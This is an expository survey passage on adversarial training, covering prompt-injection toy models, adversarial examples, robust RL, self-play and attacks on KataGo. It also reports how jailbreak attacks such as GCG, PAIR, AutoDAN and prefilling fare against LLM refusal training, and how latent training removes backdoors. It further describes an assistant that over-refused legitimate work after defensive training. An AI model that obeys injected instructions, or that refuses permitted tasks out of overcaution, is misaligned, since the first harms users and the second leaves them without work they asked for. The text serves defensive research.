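Studies disagree on whether still harder examples help more. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) trained models with GRPO on different tenths of a dataset and found the largest gains from the hardest tenth, with some differences exceeding 30 percentage points. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects when each method used the same number of generated tokens. Choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 50% raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, but produced no significant gain on four other models with the same pool of problems. For the two models that benefited, targeting a 25% success rate gave accuracy 2.8 and 1.0 points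 lower than targeting 50%.

The two models that benefited were failing more than half of the available problems, so the rule was moving their training towards easier ones. The gain also came mostly from faster early learning. On the first model, a lead of 1.9 points shrank to 0.5 when training continued for twice as long, and ordinary GRPO with a doubled learning rate did about as well as selection. Singh and colleagues planned these comparisons in advance and repeated them over many random seeds, so their result is the more convincing of the two on whether harder problems are better for the same amount of compute. The findings may still be compatible, since the hardest tenth of a dataset can include many problems that a model sometimes solves.

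Selecting from a pool can't produce a document that isn't already in it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) distinguishes two ways to go beyond the pool. One is to make prompts harder without regard to the policy, and the other is to adapt them to it. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, took the second approach with a system called eva. It samples several responses to each prompt and measures how far the best one scores above the average or the worst. It then writes variations on the prompts with large gaps, and the model trains on these variations.

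The gap is a rough estimate of regret, the quantity that PAIRED's adversary maximises, so eva comes close to adversarial training. But eva favours prompts that the model sometimes answers well over prompts it always fails. The training step can use any algorithm that learns from preferences. Ye and colleagues used eva to raise the win rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO and from 52.6% to 62.4% with the leave-one-out method.

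### A distribution that moves against the policy

Suppose an adversary sets q, the share of malicious documents, and earns the negative of the assistant's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, calls this kind of problem distributionally robust optimisation. It uses the max–min objective, and the adversary chooses a distribution from a permitted set, here a range of values for q.

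If the adversary may raise q to 5% at most, always following instructions still earns at least 0.45, and the best policy is the same as without an adversary. If the limit is 50%, following them can earn as little as −4.5, so ignoring them is better. Schott and colleagues warn that an extremely large permitted set pushes training towards a trivial policy that gives every action equal probability in every state. In this example, the trivial policy ignores every instruction.

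With a limit of 50%, training could begin at q = 1%, where the assistant learns to follow 90% of instructions and earns an average reward of 0.80. If the adversary then raises q to 50%, the same policy earns an average of −4.05. The gradient on the logit changes from +0.08 to −0.405, so the next updates lower the probability of following instructions, which the earlier updates had raised.

The reversal is slower if the first phase lasts longer, because a policy that has become nearly certain under one distribution can be slow to adapt to the next. When the policy has a 99% probability of following, the gradient at q = 50% is −0.045, about 1/25 of its size when the policy was undecided.

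Once the assistant ignores everything, its reward is 0 at any q, so the adversary can no longer affect it. If q stays above 1/11, the pair is at a Nash equilibrium. But the adversary could let q fall back to 1% without losing any reward. Following would then earn the assistant more than ignoring, and it would start to relearn to follow. A policy that no update can improve stays the best available in a fixed environment, but in a game it may stop being the best when the opponent's policy changes. Some pairs of policies cycle between strategies without settling.

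A changing distribution is also suited to a particular learner at a particular stage of training. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) argues that an adversary trained with Pinto and colleagues' method would overpower any new robot and impede its learning. Its own method learns which physical settings to sample, and researchers can reuse the sampler to train new robots.

### Telling the cases apart

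Ignoring every instruction is the best policy at q = 50% only because the assistant cannot distinguish benign documents from malicious ones. If it could, and had a separate logit for each kind, the gradient would be p(1 − p)(1 − q) on the benign logit and −10 · p(1 − p) · q on the malicious logit, where p is the probability of following an instruction in that kind of document.

With both probabilities at 0.5 and q at 50%, these gradients are +0.125 and −1.25, so the assistant becomes more likely to follow benign instructions and much less likely to follow malicious ones. The two gradients add up to −1.125, the gradient for the model that couldn't tell the cases apart. That model has a single logit for both cases, so the larger gradient determines the direction of the update and the model becomes less likely to follow benign instructions too. The final policies differ considerably in reward.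 A model that separates the cases perfectly earns 0.5 on this mix, compared with 0 for a model that ignores every instruction.

Training must include benign documents for this to work. If every document is malicious, the benign gradient is zero, so nothing rewards the assistant for following a legitimate instruction. In a real network, the two cases also share most of their weights, so training against malicious instructions can make the assistant less likely to follow benign ones. Including some benign documents is not enough, because if the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, following instructions raises its expected reward only when more than ten in eleven documents are benign.

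Language models trained to resist injections show this problem. *RAISED* (2026) describes an assistant whose user asked it to change a password from start to finish. Before defensive training, the model found the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but after the training it stopped and asked the user for the code. *RAISED* attributes such failures to one-sided training, which consistently teaches the model not to follow instructions injected through its tools but gives it much less signal for acting on legitimate guidance from the same source.

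A model can also learn to tell malicious instructions from benign ones by the wrong feature. If every malicious instruction in training comes at the end of a document and the benign ones come earlier, a model can earn full reward by ignoring all final instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found similar behaviour in models trained as defences, which often refused the second of two harmless tasks because of its position. The training mix therefore needs benign documents with instructions placed and worded like those in the attacks.

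### When reward falls as the policy improves

In a fixed environment, a lasting fall in average reward normally means that the policy has become worse. With an adversary, average reward may fall because the situations have become harder. Even a perfect assistant, which follows every benign instruction and no malicious one, earns an average of 1 − q, where q is the share of instructions that are malicious. If the adversary raises q from 1% to 50%, the assistant's average reward drops from 0.99 to 0.5, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

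Reward can also fall while a policy improves. Suppose that early in training the assistant follows 90% of both benign and malicious instructions, and q is 1%. It earns 0.80. Later it follows 95% of benign instructions and only 5% of malicious ones, but q has risen to 50%, so it earns only 0.225. The later policy is still better on both mixes. It would earn 0.94 on the early mix, while the early policy would earn −4.05 on the later one.

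Baker and colleagues saw something similar in hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to ride on top of movable boxes to get into the hiders' shelter, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes in place beforehand. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues conclude that you cannot tell from reward alone whether both sides are improving or have stagnated.

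Win rates can hide progress in self-play. *PyTAG* (2024), a study of tabletop games, found that most win rates stayed near 50% during self-play because both players improved together. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell almost to zero as the players got better, because skilled players draw.

The remedy is to test each version of a policy against the same opponents. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) ran eight separate training runs and, after every ten million interactions, had each policy play 16 games against opponents from each run. For the assistant, the equivalent is a fixed set of benign and malicious documents that neither the model nor the adversary trains on, with a separate score for each kind.

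A high reward against an adversary needs the same check, because the adversary may be weak. Vinitsky and colleagues repeated their training from different random starting points, then swapped the adversaries between runs. Policies trained against a single adversary earned high rewards against their own adversary but did extremely badly against those from other runs, even though those adversaries could apply no more force.

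## Training against worst-case inputs and disturbances

In worst-case perturbation, an adversary makes limited changes to what a policy observes or to the forces acting on it. The methods come partly from control engineering and partly from image classification, a supervised task with no reward. Classification is simpler because the network makes one decision per picture and the trainer already knows the right answer.

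### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a network labels incorrectly even though it differs only slightly from one the network labels correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. People could not see the change, but the classifier GoogLeNet gave the photograph a different label.

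Their explanation is that many small changes add up. A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how. Suppose it computes

score = 2x₁ − x₂

and chooses label A when the score is positive and label B when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.7 and gets label A. An adversary that may change each coordinate by up to 0.2 does the most damage by lowering the first, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.3, 0.5) and the score falls to 0.1, so the label survives. The drop of 0.6 is the limit, 0.2, multiplied by 3, the sum of the weights' sizes. With a limit of 0.3, the adversary can reach (0.2, 0.6). The score then falls by 0.9 to −0.2, and the label flips to B.

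An image can have thousands of inputs, so the sum of the weights' absolute values can be large. With 1,000 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, changing each input by 0.01 can move the score by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.3.

### The min–max objective for classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective that most later work uses:

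min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the adversary's change and S the set of changes it may make. L is the loss, a measure of error that acts as negative reward, so this is the earlier max–min formula with the signs reversed. Unlike that formula, it applies the worst case only within the set S around each image and still averages over images. As in ordinary training, a kind of image that is missing from the dataset contributes nothing to the objective.

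Training alternates between an inner search for δ and an outer update of the weights. The quickest inner search is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full limit, ε, in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

In the two-input example, this finds the most damaging change exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one large step can miss that change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside S if it has left. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point.

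PGD gives no proof that the change it finds is the worst one. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the searches ended at very similar losses. Much more damaging changes may exist, but gradient-based searches are unlikely to find them.

The outer update then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image, as it would for any training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner search is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice.

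In the two-input example with a limit of 0.3, the attacked input is (0.2, 0.6). One update on it, using the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a step size of 1, changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.11, −0.67). The worst-case score rises from −0.2 to 0.02, so the adversary can no longer flip the label. An ordinary update on the original input would give weights of about (2.17, −0.90) and a worst-case score of −0.11. The adversarial update raises the worst-case score more because it shrinks the second weight more, so the adversary's change to the second input lowers the score less.

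Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks trained instead with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits.

However, a weak inner search can make training look more successful than it is. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step attacks resisted those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Their digit network, trained on PGD attacks, labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinary network labelled 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% under the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the PGD-trained network was 87.3% accurate without attacks and 45.8% accurate under the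 strongest one, while an ordinary network was 95.2% accurate without attacks.

### Robust and state-adversarial decision processes

A policy makes a sequence of decisions, and a mistake in one affects the states that follow. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor for later rewards, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

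A robust Markov decision process replaces the single p with a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities and assumes the worst member of it:

max_π min_{p∈𝒫} J(π, p)

The policy still receives the true state. This setup suits uncertainty about physical properties, such as a robot's mass or limb length.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a state-adversarial version for faulty or manipulated observations. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the policy another state, ν(s), which it must pick from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on what it sees, but the environment responds from the true state:

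a ∼ π(a | ν(s)), then s′ ∼ p(s′ | s, a)

Suppose a car's satellite positioning is wrong by a metre. The error doesn't move the car, but the car steers as though it were somewhere else and may hit a wall. (An opponent in a game, by contrast, changes the true state by acting in a shared world.)

This small change to the model removes some guarantees. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is at least as good as any that randomises. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example where that fails. The adversary can mislead the best ordinary policy into choosing the wrong action in every state, so that it earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because it ignores what it sees.

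They also prove that an optimal policy, meaning one that does best from every state at once, may not exist. Making the policy safer in one state can make it worse in another. A designer can still aim for the best return from a particular starting state, but has to decide which states matter.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method for classifiers directly to simulated robots, attacking the policy's observations during training and running PPO as usual, and the policies collapsed. The table gives average episode rewards, with their own method in the last row.

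| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, strongest attack | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
| PPO with half of its steps attacked | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| PPO with every step attacked | 6 | 4 | 141 | 113 |
| PPO with a penalty for changing its actions | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

A likely reason is that a classifier is given the correct label during training even when its input is badly distorted, whereas a policy has to discover good actions by trial and error. If attacks spoil most of its early episodes, the policy has few successes to learn from.

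Zhang and colleagues' method leaves the training episodes undisturbed. For each state that the policy visits, an inner search finds the permitted observation that would change its actions most, and the objective subtracts a penalty for that change:

objective = PPO objective − κ · Σ_s max_{ŝ∈B(s)} D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

D measures the distance between two distributions over actions, and κ is the weight of the penalty. The search therefore tries to maximise the change in behaviour and doesn't estimate how much that change would reduce the reward.

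Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that the reward lost to the strongest adversary is at most a constant times the largest such distance. The constant is so large that, with a common discount factor of 0.99, the bound is useful only if the two distributions differ by less than about 1%. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Because results vary a lot between runs, they trained at least 15 policies per robot with each method, and most of the penalised policies withstood attack better than the ordinary ones.

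The results of their tests also depended heavily on the attacker. The ordinary Hopper policy still earned a reward of 2,915 under random noise, so testing with noise alone would have missed most of its weakness.

A sequel, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains a network as the adversary, alternating between training it and training the policy. Research has continued on both disturbed observations, as in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), and disturbed actions, as in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025).

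### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto and colleagues had already trained a network as the adversary in 2017, but theirs applied forces to the robot. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an unexpected force. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot experiences something like an extra push at its feet, against the direction of motion. A policy that can withstand well-chosen pushes might therefore cope with a range of simulator errors that nobody listed in advance.

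The algorithm, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), starts both networks from random weights and then trains them alternately, freezing one while it updates the other. In each phase, it runs a batch of episodes in which both networks see the state and act at every step, then updates the network in training using that network's own actions and rewards. It repeats this a fixed number of times before switching to the other network.

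Both networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and learned through Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method, and the table gives the average reward of each method's best policy in tests without disturbances.

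| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best RARL policy was 7 to 8% better on two tasks, about 1% worse on two, and equal on the pendulum. RARL's advantage was clearer across all 50 runs, with a higher mean reward on every task except the pendulum, which both methods mastered. So part of RARL's benefit was that fewer runs ended in a poor policy.

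Pinto and colleagues tested robustness in two ways. First, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies performed better, but they had trained against similar pushes. Second, they altered mass and friction. This test is more informative because the adversary had changed neither during training. RARL policies again kept more of their reward at most combinations of the two.

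The adversary's tactics were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pendulum leaned, the adversary pushed the pendulum further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pendulum upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risk leaving the track. It pushed the hopper horizontally while the hopper was in mid-air, and upward as the hopper landed, to reduce the foot's grip.

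Training against an adversary does not always help. Over one range of physical conditions, Vinitsky and colleagues' hopper did slightly worse when trained with a single adversary than with plain PPO.

### Why the permitted set matters

A policy or classifier trained this way is robust only to the changes its adversary could make. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network against pixel changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit. The kind of change also matters. RARL's adversary never falsifies observations, so training with it does not directly prepare a policy for a faulty sensor.

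If the set of allowed changes is too large, no classifier can label every attacked input correctly. Suppose the two-input classifier must give the input (0.1, 0.7) label B. It does so without an attack, because the score is −0.5. With a limit of 0.2, however, an adversary can move both this input and the first input, (0.5, 0.3), to (0.3, 0.5). The two attacked inputs are then identical but need different labels, so no classifier can get both right. Images have the same problem. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

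An adversary that is too strong can prevent a network from learning even when a solution exists. Mądry and colleagues' smallest digit networks learned to classify accurately under ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to resist the same adversary, so the small ones lacked the capacity to draw a complicated enough boundary between the digits.

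In reinforcement learning, a very strong adversary can also leave the policy with no successes to learn from, as in the walled-off mazes. Pinto and colleagues report that very large forces made learning unstable, and they treat the maximum force as an adjustable setting. They say they aim to raise the average return over the worst few per cent of conditions, which is called conditional value at risk, but they never compute that percentage.

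### Perturbing a language model's embeddings

The inner search is much harder for text than for images, because an adversary can darken a pixel slightly but can only swap or add whole tokens in a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. R2D2, an early method for training language models against adversarial suffixes, searched for them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to pick promising token swaps and then tests them on the model.

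*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search over tokens by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens. The adversary changes each embedding in the prompt by up to 5 to 10% of the average embedding's size. It can find these changes with gradient steps, as it would for pixels. One attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and an update on one batch takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes.

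Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The adversary chooses the change δ that makes the harmful answer more probable. The update then lowers

−log P(refusal | prompt + δ) + log P(harmful answer | prompt + δ)

which makes the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less so. A model could minimise this by refusing everything, so their first algorithm, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. The second, CAPO, uses a preference loss similar to DPO's that ties the model to its original version, and needs no such conversations.

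Users can't type an altered embedding, since it generally matches no token, so the method is useful only if resistance to these attacks carries over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it did when they tested models on 40 harmful requests with several attacks, including PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. PAIR succeeded on 40% of the requests against a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against a comparable model trained with CAT. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, trained with CAPO, withstood GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, on all 40 requests. Training Google's Gemma with CAPO but without any attacks made it no more robust, so the gain came from the attacks used in training. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models trained with CAT, and larger limits on δ made models more robust but less capable.

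### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, instead of its input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, build on evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it. They hypothesise that attacking the activations can reach the ability itself, whatever wording would trigger it, because activations represent more abstract features than the input does.

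Their adversary alters activations only at the positions of the prompt's tokens, in four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit at each layer. It pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer, whereas earlier versions of the method pushed it away from its correct answer in any direction. The update trains the model to refuse despite these changes.

Adding embedding and latent attacks to ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B reduced PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. Training took nine times the compute of refusal training alone, but far less than R2D2. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Because the training added both kinds of attack at once, these results don't show how much the latent attacks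 contributed. The success rates may also be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge counted were false positives.

The same approach can target other hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with DPO to remove backdoors, behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only when a secret trigger appears. The latent adversary could help bring out the behaviour even when the people removing it don't know the trigger.

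### Distributional Adversarial Training

Embedding and latent attacks search near the prompts in a dataset, but the min–max objective still averages over that dataset. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains why models that withstand elaborate attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Such prompts are natural text missing from the dataset, and they may be far from any prompt in it.

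Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), first generates more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas a standard model writes from beginning to end. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model can therefore propose prompts that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses. They then trained the model on the resulting 1,600 prompts with a modified version of CAT. They limited only the adversary's number of steps, not the size of its changes to the embeddings.

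The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, as shares of 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses a diffusion model to write prompts that fit a harmful answer. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
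| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent attacks | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The best earlier method in the comparison, which mixes token and embedding attacks, had a rate of 77% for any attack. DAT's lead comes almost entirely from inpainting, which also produced its training prompts. On GCG it did slightly worse than CAT. The result is good evidence that varied prompts and embedding attacks fix different weaknesses, since neither was enough alone, but weaker evidence that DAT covers natural language in general. DAT also lowered the model's score on XSTest, a test of whether models help with harmless requests, from 0.66 to 0.46, about as much as CAT or latent attacks did.

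The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, it resisted 39% of inpainting attacks, compared with 78% when they used the 16 most effective. Compliance with harmless requests was equal in both cases. In a separate test, a model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46% of attacks.

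### Which methods use reinforcement learning

Only some of these methods use reinforcement learning.

| Method | How the adversary searches | How the learner updates | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' classifiers | Gradient steps on pixels | Supervised loss | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | Gradient steps or a computed bound on observations | PPO or a similar algorithm, plus the penalty | Yes, for the learner |
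| RARL | TRPO | TRPO | Yes, for both |
| CAT and CAPO | Gradient steps on embeddings | Supervised or preference loss | No |
| Latent adversarial training | Gradient steps on activations | Supervised or preference loss | No |
| DAT | Choice of generated prompts, then gradient steps on embeddings | Supervised loss | No |

RARL's adversary needs trial and error because its pushes act through a physics simulator, and the algorithm doesn't compute gradients through the simulator. The language-model methods can use gradients instead because their developers specify the harmful answer in advance and can backpropagate from it to the embeddings or activations.

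The shortcut learns from fixed examples, so its loss directly discourages only the harmful answers in the dataset, not other wordings the model might have used to comply.

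## Self-play and training against competing agents

In self-play, a policy learns a game by playing against itself. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the opponents as copies or past versions of the learner. Researchers also use "self-play" for two networks that train against each other. Unlike the adversary in worst-case perturbation, an opponent in a game can make any move the rules allow.

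### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

Tesauro's backgammon network, TD-Gammon, chose the moves for both sides. It started with random weights, so its first moves were nearly random. Each improvement also made its opponent stronger, because both were the same network. Sutton and Barto report that an early version matched the best existing programs after about 300,000 games against itself.

Games between equal opponents are informative for the same reason that a model learns most from questions it answers correctly about half the time. A beginner that played only grandmasters would lose almost every game and learn little from the results. Self-play keeps the learner's win rate near 50% throughout training without anyone having to set the difficulty.

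DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play alone. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses both outputs to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the move probabilities towards the search's choices and the estimate towards the game's actual result. The improved network makes later searches stronger.

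### Zero-sum games and exploitability

Self-play is easiest to analyse in two-player zero-sum games. Let u(π, π′) be the average payoff to a player using policy π against an opponent using π′. The opponent's average payoff is then −u(π, π′).

A best response to π′ is a policy that earns the highest possible payoff against it. At a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other. The exploitability of a policy is what a best response earns against it beyond the equilibrium payoff:

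exploitability(π) = max_π′ u(π′, π) − v

Here v is the payoff the opponent would get at equilibrium. It is 0 in a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and payoffs.

In rock–paper–scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every time. Another policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is still the best response, but it wins half of the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. If a policy plays each move a third of the time, every response averages 0, so its exploitability is 0.

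All three of these policies average exactly 0 against a copy of themselves, as every policy does in a symmetric zero-sum game, so a policy's average score against itself doesn't measure how exploitable it is.

### Cycling and fictitious play

Results against earlier versions can mislead too. Suppose each new policy in rock–paper–scissors is a best response to the one before it. If the first always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each policy wins every game against its predecessor, but the three-hundredth is as exploitable as the first.

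In 1951 George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. If the first policy is rock, the second is paper, and the average is then half rock and half paper. Paper is again the best response, because it wins half of its games against this mixture and draws the rest. The learner keeps playing paper until the average contains so much of it that scissors does better. The table shows the result if the learner keeps its previous move whenever two moves are equally good.

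| Policies so far | Share of rock | Share of paper | Share of scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 976 | 33% | 36% | 31% | 0.03 |

The shares approach one third each. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

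Only the average of the policies improves, however, so keeping just the newest one gives no protection. The 977th policy, for example, always plays scissors and would always lose to rock. To benefit from fictitious play, a player has to pick one of the earlier policies at random before each game or train a single network to imitate the mixture.

### Populations of past opponents

A neural network can't compute an exact best response, and playing every earlier version before each update would take too long. The usual approximation is to save a copy of the policy at intervals and draw an opponent at random from the saved copies for each episode. If every copy is equally likely, the learner's expected reward is its average payoff against all of them, which is the quantity that fictitious play maximises. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that switched entirely to scissors would keep losing to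 the saved version that plays rock.

Some methods choose the opponents more carefully. Double oracle methods compute an equilibrium among the policies found so far, train a best response to it, and add that response to the population. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of many policies.

It is unclear how much these refinements help in practice. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) studied games in which players hide information from each other, as in poker. They computed exact exploitability for five large games and compared algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs. In these games, methods based on fictitious play and double oracle, which address theoretical failures of plain self-play, did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Neither did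 counterfactual regret minimisation, a third family of methods that adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done.

A population contains only strategies that training has already produced, so a learner may never train against a strategy that would beat it, however opponents are sampled.

### Adversarial policies for simulated robots

The robots that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) had this weakness. Their original trainers had used self-play against randomly chosen old versions of the opponent, so the policies had already practised against a population. Gleave's team froze these policies and used PPO to train new opponents against them. An adversary could observe how its target acted but couldn't access the target's weights. It received a positive reward at the end of an episode if it won and a negative one if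 it lost or drew.

One of the games, You Shall Not Pass, has a runner that must cross a finish line and a blocker that must stop it. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversary won 86%. The runner was therefore much easier to exploit than its self-play record suggested.

The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To test whether the sight of the adversary caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time.

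These results form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. The adversary beats the normal runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better than the masked runner against ordinary blockers. The game is non-transitive, meaning that no single ranking of the policies predicts which one beats which. This is less apparent in human sport, where professional sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

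Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so the runner could handle many strange opponents that were not trained to beat it. The attack was less effective in sumo, where the adversary had less freedom because falling over means losing. There it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling adversary, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did.

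The team then tried adversarial training, fine-tuning the runner for 20 million timesteps with half of the episodes against the adversary and half against a normal opponent (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the normal opponent's rose from just under half to 57%, so the runner had become worse at ordinary play. A runner fine-tuned only against the adversary also learned to resist it, but largely forgot how to play against a normal opponent.

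Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the fine-tuned runner. It won at least as often as the first adversary had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave takes the change in tactics as a sign that the runner had become meaningfully more robust, because an opponent could no longer defeat it just by confusing it. But the experiment showed no reduction in the runner's exploitability after fine-tuning.

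### Defeating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially capable, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Go was a stricter test because KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learns through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Some researchers also argue that games like Go become more transitive as players become more skilled, which was a theoretical reason to expect few such weaknesses.

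In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen versions of KataGo. An adversary that starts with random weights would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It could also run KataGo's network while planning, which helped it predict KataGo's replies. Training used only the adversary's own moves, so the adversary learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

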